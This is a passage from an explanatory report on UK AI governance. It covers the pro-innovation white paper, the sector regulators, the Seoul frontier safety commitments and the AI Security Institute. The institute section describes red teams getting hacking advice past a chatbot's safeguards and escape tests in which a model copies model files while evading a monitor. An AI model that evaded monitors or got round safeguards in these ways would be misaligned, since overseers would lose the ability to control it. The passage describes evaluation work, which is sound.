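Ministers addressed the principles to regulators, who would interpret them for companies in their fields. Ministers did not write a legal definition of AI. Macfarlanes' *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?* attributes this to the lack of any consensus on one. The white paper instead describes two characteristics that make AI hard to regulate. AI is adaptive, because it learns patterns from data, and its makers may not be able to explain those patterns. It can also be autonomous, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for what it does. Regulators could write narrower definitions for their own fields. This avoided a definition that would soon be out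 of date, but two regulators could treat the same product differently.

To reduce such conflicts, officials in central government would support the regulators. They would check whether the framework was working, assess risks that crossed sectors, watch for new risks, help companies understand the rules and keep those rules compatible with foreign ones.

Ministers also expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles, after a trial period and when parliamentary time allowed. Regulators would have to consider the principles seriously but could give more weight to other concerns. Ministers said they might drop the idea if regulators applied the principles without it. Neither Sunak's government nor its successors introduced the duty, so regulators were not legally required to consider the principles.

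### The exception of February 2024

OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the white paper. Ministers thought it was too early to write rules for such models and relied on a new taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute, to study them. Their position had shifted by February 2024, when they replied to the consultation in a second document also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

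The government announced £10 million to help regulators develop research and tools, and asked the main ones to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. The regulators mostly complied. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, matched each of the white paper's five principles to rules it already had.

Ministers also conceded that regulation by sector had a gap. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses to fit within any one regulator's remit. The law may also hold a business that buys a model responsible for a fault that only the developer can correct. Ministers concluded that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, probably including binding rules for the developers of the most capable models. But they would legislate only once they understood the risks better, had found voluntary measures inadequate, and were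 confident that a law would work without unduly harming innovation or competition.

Labour promised binding rules of this kind in its manifesto that summer but did not change the rest of the policy. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use".

### Uses or models

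The government argued for regulation by sector because the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. A chatbot that misunderstands an online clothes shopper may cause a wasted delivery, but a similar one that misunderstands a patient may delay treatment for a heart attack. A rule strict enough for medical chatbots would burden the shop for no benefit. A medicines regulator also already knows how patients come to harm, which a general AI regulator would have to learn.

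A law on models would need a way to choose which models to cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The software that the Department for Work and Pensions used to flag possible benefit fraud and the formula that lowered pupils' exam grades in 2020 were both far below that threshold, so a law covering only very large models would not have prevented the problems with either.

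The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, accepted much of this in a July 2023 report but doubted that existing regulators covered enough of the economy. Recruitment, much of employment and many public services have no regulator of their own. The institute asked lawyers to work through hypothetical cases, including a worker scored by productivity software and a benefits claimant misled by a chatbot. The lawyers found that such people would often have legal rights but little practical chance of using them, because they might never learn that AI was involved or could not afford to sue.

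Ministers replied that equality, consumer and data protection law applies in every sector, and that the new central team would look for gaps. That is true, but where no inspector covers a field, victims have to notice violations themselves and complain. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made much the same criticism in September 2026. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, repeat one of the committee's examples, in which an employer uses AI to monitor staff and disciplines somebody without good evidence. An employee who doesn't know about the software can't challenge its findings.

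The institute also argued that regulators have too little power over model developers. If a thousand businesses build products on a model with a hidden fault, each has to find the fault separately and can't fix it. The government's concession in 2024 covered only the most capable models. For other models, it relied on contracts and technical standards to pass information down the supply chain, which works better for a large bank than for a small recruiter with no bargaining power.

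The human rights committee proposed a statutory body that could test AI systems before release and withdraw risky ones. Ludlam and colleagues object that a single body might lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and law. This is a good objection to replacing the sector regulators, but it has less force against a body that examines only the models, because the MHRA could still judge medical products built on them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the government replied in November that it would keep the framework under review, and did not commit to an AI bill or a statutory body.

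MPs were most worried about money. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had asked for a narrow AI bill in August 2023, said in May 2024 that the £10 million for regulators was clearly insufficient, even compared with what the leading developers earned in Britain. An equal split among the thirteen regulators the government had written to would have given each about £770,000, enough to employ seven or eight specialists for a year at £100,000 each. Ministers presented the money as a start, and Starmer's government later promised to work with regulators to improve their skills.

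### The test of finance

Regulation by sector should have its best chance of working in finance. The FCA raises more than £700 million a year from the firms it regulates, about forty times the budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission. It can refuse to let a firm operate, demand information and impose fines. Senior managers are personally answerable for their parts of the business. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, has similar powers over the safety and soundness of banks and insurers.

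Banks used mathematical models long before ChatGPT, and the PRA's principles for managing the risks of those models also cover AI. The principles took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. They are supervisory expectations, with about the same legal force as guidance, but a bank that disregards them can expect its supervisor to intervene.

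Few other British organisations have to check their AI as thoroughly as such a bank does. If it wants to use AI to decide which small businesses get loans, it must enter the model in an inventory and grade it by importance and complexity. A named senior manager is responsible for how the bank handles model risk. The developers document the data and assumptions, and colleagues who did not build the model test it before use and again at intervals. If the model performs badly, the bank must limit or stop its use and have an alternative ready.

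The procedure is harder to follow when the bank buys the model. The bank is still responsible for testing, but the supplier may not disclose the training data and may change the model with little notice. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46 per cent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and they attributed this mainly to models from outside suppliers.

Shared suppliers create a further problem that no individual bank can solve. If ten banks use different lending models, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious fault in a given year, the chance that at least five banks have a fault in the same year is less than one in a million. If all ten use the same model, the chance that they all have a fault together is 2 per cent. Each bank could pass the PRA's tests equally well in both cases.

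Parliament had partly anticipated this in an Act of 2023, which lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" so that the financial regulators can oversee the services it provides to the sector. But the Treasury had not designated any by January 2026, when the Commons Treasury Committee published a report on AI in financial services. The committee accused the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It wanted the first designations by the end of the year, stress tests built around AI, and practical guidance from the FCA on how its rules apply to AI.

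Eight days after MPs urged supervisors in their report to be less passive about the risks of AI, the Chancellor and two other cabinet ministers wrote to the Bank about "AI-driven innovation". Two of the Bank's deputy governors replied on 1 April in *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026).

The FCA has since met part of the committee's request. In October 2026 it published its first examples of good and poor practice, drawn from tests with firms, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. This should help supervisors learn of a fault at one bank before it harms customers at another.

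The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee that month that he was not asking for new powers over AI, but he thought Parliament might eventually have to move the boundary of regulation. A financial adviser needs authorisation to recommend a pension, but a chatbot that offers only general information does not, even if a customer treats the answer as advice. Medicine has a similar gap, since a general chatbot can discuss chest pain without being a medical device.

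Firms are adopting AI faster than these discussions are progressing. A new survey by the Bank and the FCA, also covered by Legal 500, found that 86 per cent of 196 firms used AI. Of the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

Frontier models can also endanger a bank that uses no AI, because a criminal with a capable model may find flaws in the bank's software faster than its engineers can repair them. The financial authorities, the best-funded part of the British system, addressed this danger in a joint statement on cyber risks from frontier models. They can press banks to repair software faster and to rehearse for attacks, but they have no general power to make a developer test a model or delay its release.

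### Four regulators and one assistant

Many AI products fall under several regulators. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, founded in July 2020, brings together the FCA, the ICO, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law. The forum has no legal powers of its own, but its members share staff and research and try to give companies consistent answers.

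Meta's launch of Muse, a personal AI agent, in Britain in November 2026 tested this arrangement. An agent that reads a user's email, shops for them and suggests a loan may concern all four of the forum's members. The forum wrote to ministers on 16 November that it expected firms to approach regulators early, meet the relevant rules before launching such agents, and check again whenever the product changed. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that the CMA then persuaded Meta to amend its consumer terms, and that Meta voluntarily agreed with the ICO to monitor and report on the product as it developed.

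This was fast for regulators, and it shows that existing law can influence a new kind of product within days. The result also depended on Meta's cooperation. The regulators could punish a breach of consumer or data protection law, and they expected Meta to come to them before the launch, but Meta did not need a licence from them to go ahead.

In February, the ICO, Ofcom and the equality commission had told the human rights committee about this limit and about their tight budgets, which left much of their enforcement reactive. According to Computer Weekly, Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the committee, compared AI with medicines, another large industry that can do great damage as well as great good, and said nobody would dream of leaving medicines without a regulator. The witnesses still preferred better coordination between the existing regulators.

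Her comparison fits models better than it fits their uses. A medicine's maker can test it for a stated purpose before sale, and a frontier model's developer can test it for certain dangers, such as helping with a cyberattack. Nobody could test the model in advance for every office and shop that might use it. Parliament could satisfy both sides by giving one body power over the most capable models and leaving their ordinary uses to the existing regulators.

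### Sandboxes

The FCA opened a well-known sandbox for financial start-ups in 2016, eight years before the MHRA's AI Airlock. The white paper promised a sandbox for AI in general. This became an advice service that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum ran for a year from April 2024, which answered companies' questions about rules that fell under more than one of its member regulators.

In October 2025, Starmer's government asked for views on a more ambitious plan, the AI Growth Lab, which would let companies test AI products across several sectors with some legal requirements relaxed. Ministers lacked the powers to do this, so in June 2026 they began with an advisory version for legal services. Three legal regulators and the ICO advise companies that build tools for solicitors and conveyancers. The Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal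 services* says that taking part does not amount to approval and that companies must obey the same law as before.

The government wants to obtain the missing powers through the Regulating for Growth Bill, which it announced in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) describes a bill about regulation across the whole economy, with no proposed duty on AI developers to make their models safe. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes that the speech had no dedicated AI bill and that AI featured only marginally in other bills, including this one. Some websites wrongly describe the bill as an AI safety law.

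The bill would let ministers temporarily change or suspend existing laws so that businesses could test products on real customers. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) outlines the process. If a traffic law prevented a company from running delivery robots, one of the uses the Treasury has suggested, officials would identify the law as a barrier and ministers would make legislation to create a sandbox. The company would apply to join, agree the limits and safeguards, and run the robots for a fixed period while officials monitored the trial, which they could pause or stop. If the results were good, ministers could propose making the change permanent for everyone.

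The case for this is reasonable. British shipping law assumes that a master and crew are on board, so an uncrewed ship may break a rule that does nothing for its safety. The head of Ocean Infinity, which operates such vessels, says in the Department for Business & Trade's *UK to become world's fastest market to commercialise innovation with regulatory shake-up* that the company has solved its technological problems but that regulation has not moved as quickly. A supervised trial is a better way to find out which rules matter than repealing them.

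But a short trial of delivery robots or self-driving cars provides little evidence about rare accidents. Even after 3,000 deliveries without an injury, officials could not rule out that a national service making a million deliveries a year would injure nearly a thousand people. Officials would need to keep collecting data after making a change permanent, and be willing to reverse it.

The bill would also strengthen the "growth duty", under which many regulators must consider the effect of their decisions on the economy. The briefing notes list the Health and Safety Executive among those affected. Ministers could issue "strategic steers" to tell each regulator what growth means in its field, and regulators would have to report on their progress. The government says that the bill "is not about deregulation" and that core duties such as safety will still come first. In *The Regulating For Growth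 Bill*, Carr (2026), who had spent three years on proposals for a broader bill about regulators, wrote that one half of this one was probably necessary but insufficient and that the other half would do more harm than good.

The growth duty fits poorly with the approach ministers took in 2023. They thought then that regulators might need a legal duty to consider safety, fairness and the other AI principles, but never introduced one. A regulator short of money will probably put its statutory duties first, and the bill would strengthen only the growth duty.

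The plan continued after the government that announced it left office. On 7 September 2026 Burnham's Chancellor, John Healey, said the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). The bill had not become law by early December, so no company could yet test an AI product under its relaxed rules.

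## The Bletchley and Seoul summits and the companies' voluntary commitments

The 2023 white paper gave regulators principles for the uses of AI but put no duties on the companies that build the most capable models. Rishi Sunak's government tried to fill this gap by agreement, first with other governments at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and then with the companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised more than any British law required, but nobody could enforce the promises. By the end of 2025, eight of the twenty companies had not published the safety frameworks they had promised.

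### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Sunak became prime minister, and it had about 100 million monthly users by early 2023. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and the technology investor Ian Hogarth. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, published a one-sentence open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

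The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the second letter, so ministers could not easily dismiss it as the work of outsiders. All three met Sunak that month and told him that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI, according to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman's *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The Lords AI committee had suggested such a summit in 2018. Sunak announced one in June and put Hogarth in charge of the government's £100 million AI taskforce, which shifted its focus from building British capability to safety.

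In a speech shortly before the summit, Sunak said that developers should not be "marking their own homework". He wanted outside checks on them but was not going to require these by law. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, because the government could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

The main dispute before the summit was over whether to invite China. Hawks in the Conservative Party opposed it, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. His team had the better argument, since a criminal in Britain can use a dangerous model no matter where its developer is based. China sent a vice-minister and endorsed the summit's declaration, but it did not join the narrower discussion of testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists ten countries, the EU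 and the leading Western developers, but not China.

### What the governments agreed

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, and New Zealand joined a year later. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments thought this could happen through deliberate misuse or a failure to control a system, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing. Getting the United States and China to agree on such a warning was an achievement.

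The governments agreed on very little action. They did not limit what companies may build, require testing, set a date for any rule or appoint anyone to check progress. They agreed only to "encourage" developers to be open about their plans, and accepted that policies might differ between countries. The declaration does not mention military uses or a pause in development. Governments could sign it without changing anything, which probably helps explain the large number of signatories.

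The summit's most lasting product was a scientific report on what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. A minister told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, would lead the work. His team published an interim version for Seoul and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. AISI, which Sunak launched at Bletchley, provided the staff to run the project. The experts make no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can still use the same evidence. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), cites the companies' own safety frameworks and several outside assessments of them.

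### A menu for the companies

Before the summit, ministers had asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. Officials prepared a guide to what a good policy might contain, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), which describes nine processes. Many companies had already promised six of them at the White House that July:

- testing models for dangerous abilities, with help from outsiders
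- sharing information about models and incidents
- protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft
- letting outsiders report security flaws
- labelling material made by AI
- researching the risks of AI.

Two more were monitoring models for misuse and removing dangerous material from training data. The ninth, "responsible capability scaling", was the most important for later policy. Under it, a developer decides in advance which test results would show that a model is too dangerous without extra safeguards, and what those safeguards should be. For example, a company might decide that any model able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus needs much stronger filters and security. If a new model had that ability and the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause.

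Officials wanted these thresholds to be specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. They also advised companies to act at a lower level than the one they feared, in case a model improved faster than expected. They conceded that existing tests could not reliably detect every risk.

This was good advice, and most companies still do not follow all of it. It had even less force than ordinary guidance because officials wrote that they were not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies.

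### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit. On its first day, 21 May 2024, they announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in Paris. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

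AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What the company promises | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess severe risks before it deploys a model and, as appropriate, before and during training | When to involve outside testers |
| II | To set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models are | Where the thresholds are, after input from others |
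| III | To explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | Whether the remaining risk is low enough |
| V | To keep improving its assessments and safeguards | How much to spend |
| VI | To keep the promises above and give staff the responsibility and resources to do so | How to check its own compliance |
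| VII | To be open with the public about all this | What is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders, including governments, help to assess its models and its compliance | Whether to involve any |

Paragraph IV is the most demanding. A company would have to abandon a new model if it found that the model would greatly help someone to build a biological weapon and that users could get round every filter it tried. This would apply even if the company had spent a billion pounds on the model and a rival was about to release something similar. The promise covers development as well as release, which is important because a thief could steal a model that the company never released. But the company also sets the risk threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards, so it could avoid having to stop by setting the threshold very high.

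The commitments include no penalty and no inspector. Under them, companies should share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their "home governments", meaning the government of the country where they have their headquarters. None of the twenty companies has its headquarters in Britain (DeepMind belongs to Google), so the British government, which had done the most to obtain the commitments, was not the home government of any of them.

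Sunak called the agreement a precedent for global standards. Bengio also welcomed it but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The UK government said that 27 countries also agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. These would have given outsiders a standard for judging the companies' own thresholds, but the countries did not agree on any at Paris.

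### Who published a framework

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, tracked the published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Soon after the deadline of 10 February 2025, the list included 11 of the 20 companies, although xAI had published only a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the original 16 companies more strictly and found that ten, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F.

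Nvidia published a framework later in 2025, and METR counted 12 that December. Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese signatories still had none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a 2025 paper, treats all eight of these companies as having broken their commitment.

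The count understates compliance among the companies that mattered most, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published something. But Mistral and the Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, and a developer cannot recall a downloaded model if somebody later discovers a dangerous ability. Assessing models before release is therefore especially important for these companies.

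### What the frameworks are worth

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, largely adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is judged by the standards of much older ones. The scores also measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. However, a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have promised much more.

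The thresholds were a particular weakness. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 per cent, because companies mostly described research they planned to do.

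Some companies have since weakened their frameworks. In August 2025 xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several promises. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. This is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available, but it could let standards slip over time. If two rivals take turns releasing models, each 10 per cent riskier than the other's latest, the risk after ten releases is 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times the starting level, even though neither company has broken its own rule.

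In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally when it issued the third version of its policy. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The argument is serious but hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, which makes no exception for competition. It is also a good argument for a law that would stop every developer at the same point.

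The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic explained its changes at length, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes by xAI and Google DeepMind. Even well-explained changes can be hard to follow. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by November 2026, five of them that year.

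### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests, and described the model as better than its rivals. Fortune (2025) pointed out the omission two weeks later. The head of product for Gemini said that the release was experimental and that Google had already run the tests. But by then Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

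TIME reported that Google published a short document 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added 17 pages of results, which showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The company mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

That August, 63 politicians, including MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust". PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, organised their *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and say which outside bodies test each model and when.

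Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said its models underwent rigorous checks, including by AISI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It also told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after releasing it.

The wording of the commitments gave Google a defence. Google said it had assessed the model before release, as paragraph I requires, and paragraphs VII and VIII set no deadline for telling the public. The politicians also understated what Google had published by late April. But their main complaint was fair, because a safety report that comes a month late cannot help anyone decide whether to use a model, and AISI could not have warned against a release that had already happened.

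OpenAI also published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 by the time of the letter. OpenAI did not produce one for GPT-4.1, saying that it was not a frontier model. The Seoul text defines frontier AI only in general terms, so each company decides which of its models the promises cover.

### Paris and the change of subject

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States did not. Keir Starmer's government said it agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

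The explanation is plausible, because the Paris declaration contained much less about catastrophic risks than the Bletchley Declaration. It is not wholly convincing, because Britain had written much of the Bletchley Declaration, which was hardly more practical about governance. Many observers suspected that ministers wanted to stay close to Donald Trump's administration, whose vice-president, JD Vance, had used the summit to attack heavy regulation. Downing Street said it did not know why the United States had refused to sign. AISI's change of name three days later fits the ministers' stated concern with national security but would also have pleased Washington.

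The summits' focus began to change while Britain was still a host. At Seoul, governments put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. China did not sign the main declaration there. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment, jobs and the environment. India's AI Impact Summit, held in February 2026, focused on development and wider access to AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

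Each host chooses the summit's agenda, and most of the countries that attend will buy frontier models rather than build them, so they naturally care about access. But the change in agenda left no official forum for reviewing the Seoul commitments. The companies had accepted the Paris summit as their deadline, and METR and the Midas Project, rather than the governments, counted which companies had met it.

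### Did the pledges lead to law or delay it?

Other jurisdictions have turned parts of the pledges into law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models have legal duties, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must also decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before developing it further or releasing it. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

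The Seoul summit was only partly responsible for the companies' frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs when they signed, and the Seoul text drew on them. But the other nine companies published theirs afterwards, which made it harder for the industry to tell legislators that requiring companies to publish frameworks was impractical.

The argument that the pledges delayed British legislation relies mainly on ministers' statements. Sunak's government wrote in February 2024 that it would legislate only once it had found voluntary measures inadequate. In May 2024 it obtained new voluntary measures, with a deadline of February 2025. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, had responded to the Bletchley summit by demanding binding rules immediately.

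This probably exaggerates the effect of the pledges. Sunak had ruled out early legislation before any company signed at Seoul, and Labour promised a law in its manifesto despite the commitments. A better criticism is that Starmer's government did not legislate after the deadline passed. By the spring of 2025 ministers could see which companies had published nothing, which had written vague thresholds and which had released a model without a safety report. Sunak's government had said that such inadequacies would justify a law. California can now fine Google for breaking its own safety framework, but Britain cannot, even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters there.

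## The AI Safety Institute, later the AI Security Institute

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments still mostly judged their own models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the British government a way to check those models. Its researchers measure what a new model can do, try to defeat its safeguards and tell the developer what they found, often before release. They have far more technical skill than the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had but, like the Centre, they lack legal powers. In September 2026 Anthropic launched its most advanced model without letting them test it.

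### From a taskforce to an institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced the £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. Foundation models are general-purpose models that companies can adapt to many tasks. Ian Hogarth, who became the taskforce's chair that June, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Anthropic's value was about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon reach $900 billion. Hogarth called selling the shares expensive but right.

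The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit that November. Its mission, set out in the UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, which is the job of a scientific adviser rather than a regulator.

Between October 2023 and February 2024 the institute hired 23 researchers and began testing models before release, and by May its technical team had passed 30, according to its progress reports. Two years later it had about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million for 2026. The American figure covers a single year, so the two are not directly comparable, but the gap is still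 large.

AISI pays its staff up to £145,000 a year, apart from senior leaders. That is generous for the civil service, but some staff gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that many will leave after a few years.

Its directors have come from inside government. Adam Beaumont, who replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, in autumn 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* also reports that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had become the prime minister's AI adviser that August. AISI therefore had direct access to Downing Street almost a year before Andy Burnham moved it into the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, was director by September 2026.

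The October 2026 Budget gave AISI another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing new systems and developing technical standards. The Chancellor also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

### What the new name changed

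When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, DSIT (2025) called the change a "reset". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. Some evidence supports each description.

DSIT said in a press release, quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI also edited its website, replacing "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for testing models and removing references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare.

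The institute's remit still included loss of control over AI. In his statement, as published by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, includes a programme on autonomous systems, as well as programmes on cyberattacks, crime, dangerous science, societal resilience and the manipulation of people. AISI also continued its social research, and later published studies of political persuasion by chatbots and of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support.

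The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute feared that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI, which carry their own risks. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, thought ministers had made the change mainly to please Donald Trump, but welcomed it because work on catastrophic risks would attract less political opposition if it were separated from work on bias.

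Judging by what AISI has published since it was renamed, its work has changed little. The renaming mainly disappointed people who had hoped that a well-funded public body would test frontier models for discrimination before release, which the ICO and the equality commission cannot do.

### An evaluation, step by step

AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and has worked this way with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The developer lets the institute's researchers use a model before release, sometimes with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. AISI wants to know the most a model can do, because a determined user might get past the filters or a thief might steal the model. Developers do not tell AISI how they trained their leading models, and they sometimes limit what the researchers can see. In a 2026 study, the researchers could not read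 all the written reasoning that two OpenAI models produced.

The researchers then choose tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, explains the main kinds. The simplest are two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry. For comparison, AISI gave the questions to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By 2025 the best model had scored 60 per cent higher than the biology experts, which implies a score of about 61 per cent.

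A model that can answer many biology questions may still be little help in a laboratory, so AISI also asks models to write instructions for experiments. A second AI system marks the instructions out of ten, and a mark below five means they lack an essential step. Researchers have carried out some of the instructions in a laboratory to check the marking.

Other studies measure how much a model helps a person. In one, people without a scientific background had to write a plan for recovering a virus. The odds of a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. At that ratio, if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 54 per cent of the other group would have.

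For cyberattacks, the basic test is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI grades these exercises from beginner level to tasks that usually require ten years' experience. It also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where the model must carry out a whole attack.

Researchers separately test the abilities a model would need to escape human control, because waiting for an escape would be unsafe. One set of 50 tasks covers what a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model has to copy the files that make up an AI model while doing an ordinary job and avoiding detection by a monitoring system.

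A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then tries to get dangerous answers out of the model with its safeguards on. It shares the results with the developer, which tries to fix the weaknesses and reports back. The Star describes a team that took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's latest chatbot.

AISI publishes many of its cyber results but shares much of its other research only with certain companies and government agencies. It also withholds details of its most dangerous tasks. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking some of the most important findings.

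If the results are alarming, AISI can warn the developer, ministers and the public. It cannot delay the release, which is the developer's decision.

### Shared tools and paid research

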